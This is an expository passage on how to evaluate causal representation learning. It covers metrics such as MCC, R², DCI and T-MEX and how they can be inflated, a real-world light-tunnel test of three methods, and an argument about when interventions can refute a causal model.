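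MCC computed with ordinary correlations suits a claim of recovery up to order and scale, but it is too strict for element-wise recovery. If a model learns a Gaussian variable z as z³, it has recovered the variable element-wise, yet the correlation is only 0.77. Rank correlation, which compares only how the values rank, is 1.

R² is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression on the learned coordinates explains. A linear regression on all the coordinates tests affine recovery, but it can't show that the variables are separated, because a rotated pair of coordinates predicts the true pair perfectly. To test block recovery, one fits a separate flexible regression on each learned block. A block should predict its own variables well, but it will also predict some of the others if the true variables are related. The baseline for its R² on those others is therefore the R² obtained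 from the block's true variables, not zero.

DCI disentanglement starts from a model that predicts each true variable from the learned coordinates and records how much each coordinate contributed. A coordinate whose contributions all go to one variable scores 1, and a coordinate that contributes equally to all d variables scores 0. In between, the score is

1 − H/log d,

where H is the entropy of the coordinate's shares. With two variables, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.53. The overall score averages over coordinates, with more weight on those that contributed more.

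Structural Hamming distance measures errors in the graph by counting the arrows that appear in the estimated graph or the true graph but not both. Some papers count a reversed arrow as one error and others as two. The distance means little without the number of true arrows, since a method that returned no arrows would score that number. A distance of zero does not show that the variables were recovered, since a method can find the right graph with the wrong variables.

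| Claim | Suitable measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery up to order and scale | MCC with ordinary correlations | Mixing, if the true variables are correlated |
| Element-wise recovery | MCC with rank correlations | The same |
| Affine recovery | Linear R² from all coordinates | Whether any coordinate represents one variable |
| Block recovery | Flexible R² from each block | Whether the block also contains other variables, unless one compares it with the true block |
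| Recovery of the graph | Structural Hamming distance | Whether the arrows connect the right variables |

### How correlation hides mixing

MCC works well when the true variables are independent, but variables that cause one another usually are not. Take two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose that a model learns

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂, ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂.

The covariance of ẑ₁ with z₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1.25 + ρ. The correlation between them is therefore

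(1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ).

The second pair has the same correlation, so this is also the MCC.

| Correlation between z₁ and z₂ | MCC of the same mixture |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.93 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The learned coordinates are equally mixed in every row. Joshi and colleagues derive the general formula, and in their tests MCC reached 0.97 for coordinates that were still mixtures. They built these coordinates directly from the true variables instead of training a network, so the high scores came from the measure itself rather than from any method.

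A model can even lose a dimension with little effect on the MCC. If z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and both learned coordinates equal z₁ + z₂, the MCC is 0.97. R² is also high, because the sum predicts 95% of the variance of each variable.

Errors that barely lower the MCC can make a causal conclusion wrong. In the earlier chain, stress suppresses division through z₂ = −0.8z₁ + ε₂. Suppose a model recovers stress exactly but learns division as z₂ + 0.5z₁. The MCC is 0.96, yet a regression of learned division on stress gives an effect of −0.3 instead of −0.8. If the model instead learns z₂ + 0.8z₁, which is just the noise ε₂, the estimated effect is zero, but the MCC is still 0.89. Linear R² is 1 in both cases.

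For correlated variables, Joshi and colleagues recommend R² over MCC. R² is a good check of whether the variables were recovered up to an affine map, but, as the chain shows, it cannot support a claim that they are separate. DCI disentanglement distinguishes mixed coordinates from separate ones better than MCC does. However, in their tests it fell almost to zero for even moderate mixing, so it could not be used to distinguish a slightly flawed representation from a useless one.

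### Testing what a coordinate should not contain

Regressing in the opposite direction, with ẑ₁ as the outcome and both true variables as predictors, avoids the problem. The coefficients are 1 and 0.5 whatever the correlation between the true variables, and the 0.5 shows that ẑ₁ mixes them. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, develop a more general test of this kind. They treat learned coordinates as measurements of the causal variables, as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. A thermometer with an uneven scale can still be useful, but one that also responds to humidity would mislead anyone trying to separate the effects of temperature and humidity.

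To compute the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity (T-MEX) score, the analyst first states which true variables each learned coordinate or block should measure. A statistical test then checks, for each pair of a true variable and a learned coordinate, whether the two remain dependent when all the other true variables are held fixed. The score is the number of test results that differ from the stated pattern, so zero is best. The same procedure works for element-wise and block recovery, since the analyst can state that a block measures several variables.

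A perfect representation can score above zero because the tests make errors. According to *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, its expected score is the tests' false-alarm rate times the number of links that should be absent, plus their miss rate times the number that should be present. With five variables and five coordinates, 20 links should be absent and five present. If the tests give false alarms 5% of the time and miss 10% of real links, the expected score is 20 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5.

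Holding the other variables fixed removes the inflation from correlation. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX gave a perfect representation the same result however correlated the variables were, although the test needed about 500 samples to be reliable. Each test gives only a yes or no, so a trace of another variable counts as much as an even blend, and a large enough sample will detect any trace. A small sample may miss serious mixing. If one variable almost determines another, holding the first fixed leaves too little variation in the second to test.

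Like the other measures, T-MEX requires the variables' true values. Yao and colleagues validated it on simulations and ecological videos. To use it on data such as gene counts, someone would first have to measure the activity of each gene program in another way.

### Random codes and missing variables

MCC can be high for pure noise if the sample is small. For n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables typically misses zero by about 1/√n. MCC then picks the best match among the m learned coordinates, which pushes the average up. Joshi and colleagues estimate that random codes score at least about

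√(2 log m/n)

when there are many more codes than true variables. In their tests with equal numbers of codes and variables, random codes scored about 0.3 with ten samples per code, 0.83 with two, and 0.95 with one.

They warn against trusting MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per code. This ratio seems to be only a rough guide, because with two samples per code their formula gives an MCC of 0.48 for ten codes but 0.08 for a thousand. It is safer to score random codes with the same number of samples, codes and variables as the real test, which Joshi and colleagues also advise. R² on held-out data stayed near zero for random codes throughout.

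Missing variables are the opposite case, because R² detects them and MCC does not. Suppose a representation keeps only one of ten independent variables. MCC is 1 because it averages only over the coordinates in the representation, while R² averages 0.1 because nothing in the representation predicts the nine missing variables.

The paper's results for DCI disentanglement conflict. It proves that the score tends to 1 as the sample grows, because a missing variable receives no contributions and so has no weight in the average. One figure shows perfect disentanglement with nine of ten variables lost, but according to another figure's caption, the score declined as variables were dropped. The difference may come from software that scales the contributions to each variable to sum to one, which gives weight even to variables that no coordinate predicts. The informativeness part of DCI is therefore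 worth reporting too, since it measures how well the coordinates predict every variable.

A representation can leave out a variable without losing information if that variable can be calculated from the ones that remain. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage is current times resistance, so a representation with current and resistance already determines the voltage. But when Joshi and colleagues simulated a variable fixed by two others, dropping it lowered R² as much as dropping an independent variable would have.

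Scores can also mislead when a representation has more coordinates than there are variables. A model may represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it. In the tests, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per variable to 0.65 with ten, although the codes still determined every variable. DCI instead scored linear mixtures too high, rising from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of mixed coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of variables.

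### A test with real light

Even with a suitable measure, testing a method on simulated data that satisfy all its assumptions reveals little about its practical use. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge used a physical device in which they controlled the true causes of the measurements. This device, the light tunnel, has a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizers between them. The latent variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. The measurements are photographs and readings from light, current and angle sensors.

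Pixel values are roughly linear in the brightness of the lights until the camera saturates in the centre of the image. The polarizers dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarizer frames make a halo around the image that reveals each angle separately.

The researchers trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images to confirm that the photographs contained the necessary information. The network predicted the five variables in new images with an average R² of 0.976, so a method's failure on these images can't be attributed to missing information.

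The researchers also built a simulator of the tunnel that takes the same inputs but produces measurements without noise. They ran each test on both real and simulated data. If a method works on the simulated data but fails on the real data, the likely cause is the difference between the two datasets.

To meet the assumptions of the contrastive, classifier-based estimator of Buchholz and colleagues, the researchers drew the five inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. They collected 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, one per variable, for a total of 60,000. Each intervention shifted the mean of its target variable.

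| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

These are averages over five training runs. The researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph had, so each missing arrow means there is also a false one. On the simulated images, the method misplaced one arrow in every run. On the real images, it misplaced nearly four on average, and the graphs varied greatly from run to run. Searching over 54 combinations of training settings did not help, and the average scores were between 0.18 and 0.36.

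An MCC of 0.285 is well above the roughly 0.02 that random codes would score on a test set of 6,000 images, so the method probably detected something, but it was far from recovering the variables. The simulated result may also be slightly inflated because the true variables were correlated.

The researchers conclude that the method is very sensitive to measurement noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add their own noise, and the polarizer angles change how strong the noise is. Neither the method's software nor the usual model of independent additive noise accounts for this. But the simulator also blurred some of the fine reflections around the edge of the image, where the information about the separate angles is. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show how much of the drop the noise explains.

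The multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues searches for variables that several instruments share. The researchers paired the photographs with three other views: a set of current and light readings that depend only on the three colours, and one sensor for each of the two polarizer angles.

The method recovered the colours fairly well from the photographs and the first set of readings. In the search over training settings, R² was typically about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and almost 0.9 for blue. This was surprising, because different colours can produce similar readings, which violates an assumption of the theorem. The method failed on the angles, even though the assumption held for them. Each angle sensor gives an almost exact copy of its angle, and the encoders for those sensors learned to output it, but the image encoder did not learn to find the same angle in the photographs.

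That encoder could find the angles, since it predicted them with an R² of 0.993 when the researchers trained it with labels. After seeing the results, they guessed that colours are easier to find with the training objective because a photograph stores red, green and blue in separate channels, while the angles leave only subtle traces. The method did about equally well on real and simulated data.

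**CITRIS** uses sequences of images with a label for each intervention. The researchers recorded 100,000 steps of a process in which, for example, green tended to follow red and blue tended to follow green. At each step, they intervened on one randomly chosen variable or, 30% of the time, on none.

CITRIS should learn one group of coordinates per variable. On the real data, each group predicted its own variable with an average R² of only 0.092, while the highest R² for the wrong variable was 0.620. On the simulated data, these values were 0.120 and 0.636. Training for twice as long and changing the number of coordinates did not improve the results. The researchers left out the original procedure's step of using the true variables to choose among trained models, because a real user would not have those variables. Scores from earlier in training showed no sign that leaving out this step had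 hurt the result.

### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A theorem can fail to help because its assumptions are false, which more training cannot correct. Training can also fail to find the solution that the theorem describes, and a weaker assumption will not help a network that is stuck at a poor solution.

The contrastive method's different results on real and simulated images suggest that it makes a false assumption about how the tunnel produces its measurements. The other two methods failed on both real data and noiseless simulated data, so noise alone cannot explain their failure. Gamella, Bing and Runge suspect a combination of false assumptions and failed training, but they cannot rule out a poor choice of network or too little data.

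On simulated data, a developer can separate the two problems further by computing the training objective at the true variables. If the learned solution scores worse than the true variables, training has missed a better solution. If a wrong solution scores as well or better, more training is unlikely to help, and the cause is the assumptions, the objective or the sample size.

The researchers acknowledge that the light tunnel is a limited test. They generated the causal relations among the inputs, so only the step from latent variables to measurements was real. The test therefore cannot show whether linear causal equations or single-node interventions are realistic. Failure on such a simple system is reason to doubt that a method will work on harder ones, but passing does not guarantee that it will. The researchers tested three methods, chosen partly because their code was available, so the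 results don't establish how other methods would perform.

The revised version of the paper, which followed discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, makes clear that different inputs do produce different images and corrects a false statement about the R² measure in the multi-view test.

The work also exposed problems with reproducibility. The methods often lacked public, documented and tested code, and small choices in preparing the data or designing the network sometimes changed the results drastically. In early trials, the contrastive method failed when the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean, which a user studying unknown variables could easily overlook. The researchers reproduced the original simulated experiments before running their own, but still needed help from the methods' inventors to get two of the three methods working.

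Simulators designed independently of the methods being tested provide an intermediate test. CausalVerse, a 2025 benchmark by Guangyi Chen, Yunlong Deng and colleagues, offers detailed simulations that users can configure. Such a benchmark reduces the temptation to choose data that suit one's own method, but it cannot reproduce every artefact of a real camera. Real devices with known inputs, such as the light tunnel or the robot arm used to test score-based recovery, are harder to build but closer to practice.

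### From recovered variables to causal claims

Suppose that a method passes all these checks and has found the right variables and the right graph. It might still give wrong predictions about what happens when someone acts on the system. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show this with two variables, where z₁ causes z₂:

z₂ = ½z₁ + noise.

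Both variables have variance 1. Three actions are possible in the world, with these results:

| Action | Mean of z₁ | Mean of z₂ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| First | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The two actions are perfect interventions, the first on z₁ and the second on z₂. If the mixing is linear, the theorem of Squires and colleagues guarantees that data from the untreated system and from both actions identify the arrow between the variables, and the variables themselves up to order and scale.

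Now someone takes the third action, which was not in the training data. It gives z₁ the same distribution as the first action did. A user who therefore treats it as the same intervention on z₁ will predict a mean of ½ for z₂, but the actual mean is 1 because the third action also shifted the mechanism of z₂ by ½. The user could not have learned this from the training data. For example, a new drug might raise stress exactly as much as a known CRISPR edit does, but also affect cell division directly.

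A defender of the model can deny that it made a wrong prediction by saying that the third action does not intervene on z₁ alone. This reply is mathematically valid, but the only reason to give it here is that z₂ did not behave as predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that if this reply is always allowed, the model is impossible to refute.

A dialogue about two quantities illustrates the problem. One speaker believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. The other speaker sets B to 5, but A also changes. The first speaker answers that this action must have intervened on A as well, and counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A stays unchanged. When A does stay unchanged, someone who believes that B causes A could use the same excuse, because their model predicts that A should have changed. If each side accepts only the experiments that match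 its model, no experiment can decide between them.

The paper proves that this circularity is hard to avoid. It considers four reasonable rules for deciding which real actions count as which interventions in a model:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
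- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependences the graph does not allow does not count as an intervention.

Together, these rules imply that an action counts as an intervention only when the model predicts its effects correctly, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the untreated data. Making a model testable requires dropping at least one rule, but dropping only the last does not help if the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables.

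One option is to count an action as an intervention on z₁ whenever it gives z₁ the intended new distribution, whatever happens to z₂. Under this rule, the third action refutes the model. If every possible action is a single-node intervention, a model with the right variables and graph passes, as does any version that only reorders the variables or applies element-wise maps to them. This assumption covers every action users might take later, which is more than an identifiability theorem requires. Another option is to count only the simplest action that produces the intended change, but then someone has to decide which actions are simple.

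A poor choice of variable can cause the same problem, as the earlier example of total cholesterol shows. In a stylised model by Jørgensen and colleagues, one unit of LDL raises a heart-disease score by 2 and one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. When LDL and HDL are independent and have equal variance, the score rises by ½ on average for each unit of total cholesterol. But adding a unit of LDL raises the score and adding a unit of HDL lowers it, even though both increase total cholesterol by the same amount, so no single effect of total cholesterol predicts both results.

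Combining variables is sometimes appropriate. If LDL and HDL had the same effect on the heart, their total would predict the result of changing either or both. Keeping them as separate variables could then give worse predictions under the single-target rule, because an action that changed both would be treated as an intervention on only one. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that there is no unique causal representation, and that a good one depends on the actions whose effects the user wants to predict.

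Their argument implies that recovery alone cannot support a claim about new actions. This is compatible with identifiability theorems, which concern recovering variables and graphs from stated environments. In many laboratories, established protocols give some reason to believe that an action has one target, but newer fields may have no such conventions. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest, which developers could attempt through several training methods, each of which might also change other traits.

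A direct test is to leave one experiment out of training, preferably one similar to the actions the user plans to take. Before looking at the result, the analyst writes down which learned variable the experiment should change and how the others will respond. In the two-variable example, training on the first two actions and holding out the third would have exposed the error. The test works even when the true latent values are unknown, because the analyst can compare predicted and actual measurements. It shows little if the analyst can add targets after a prediction fails.
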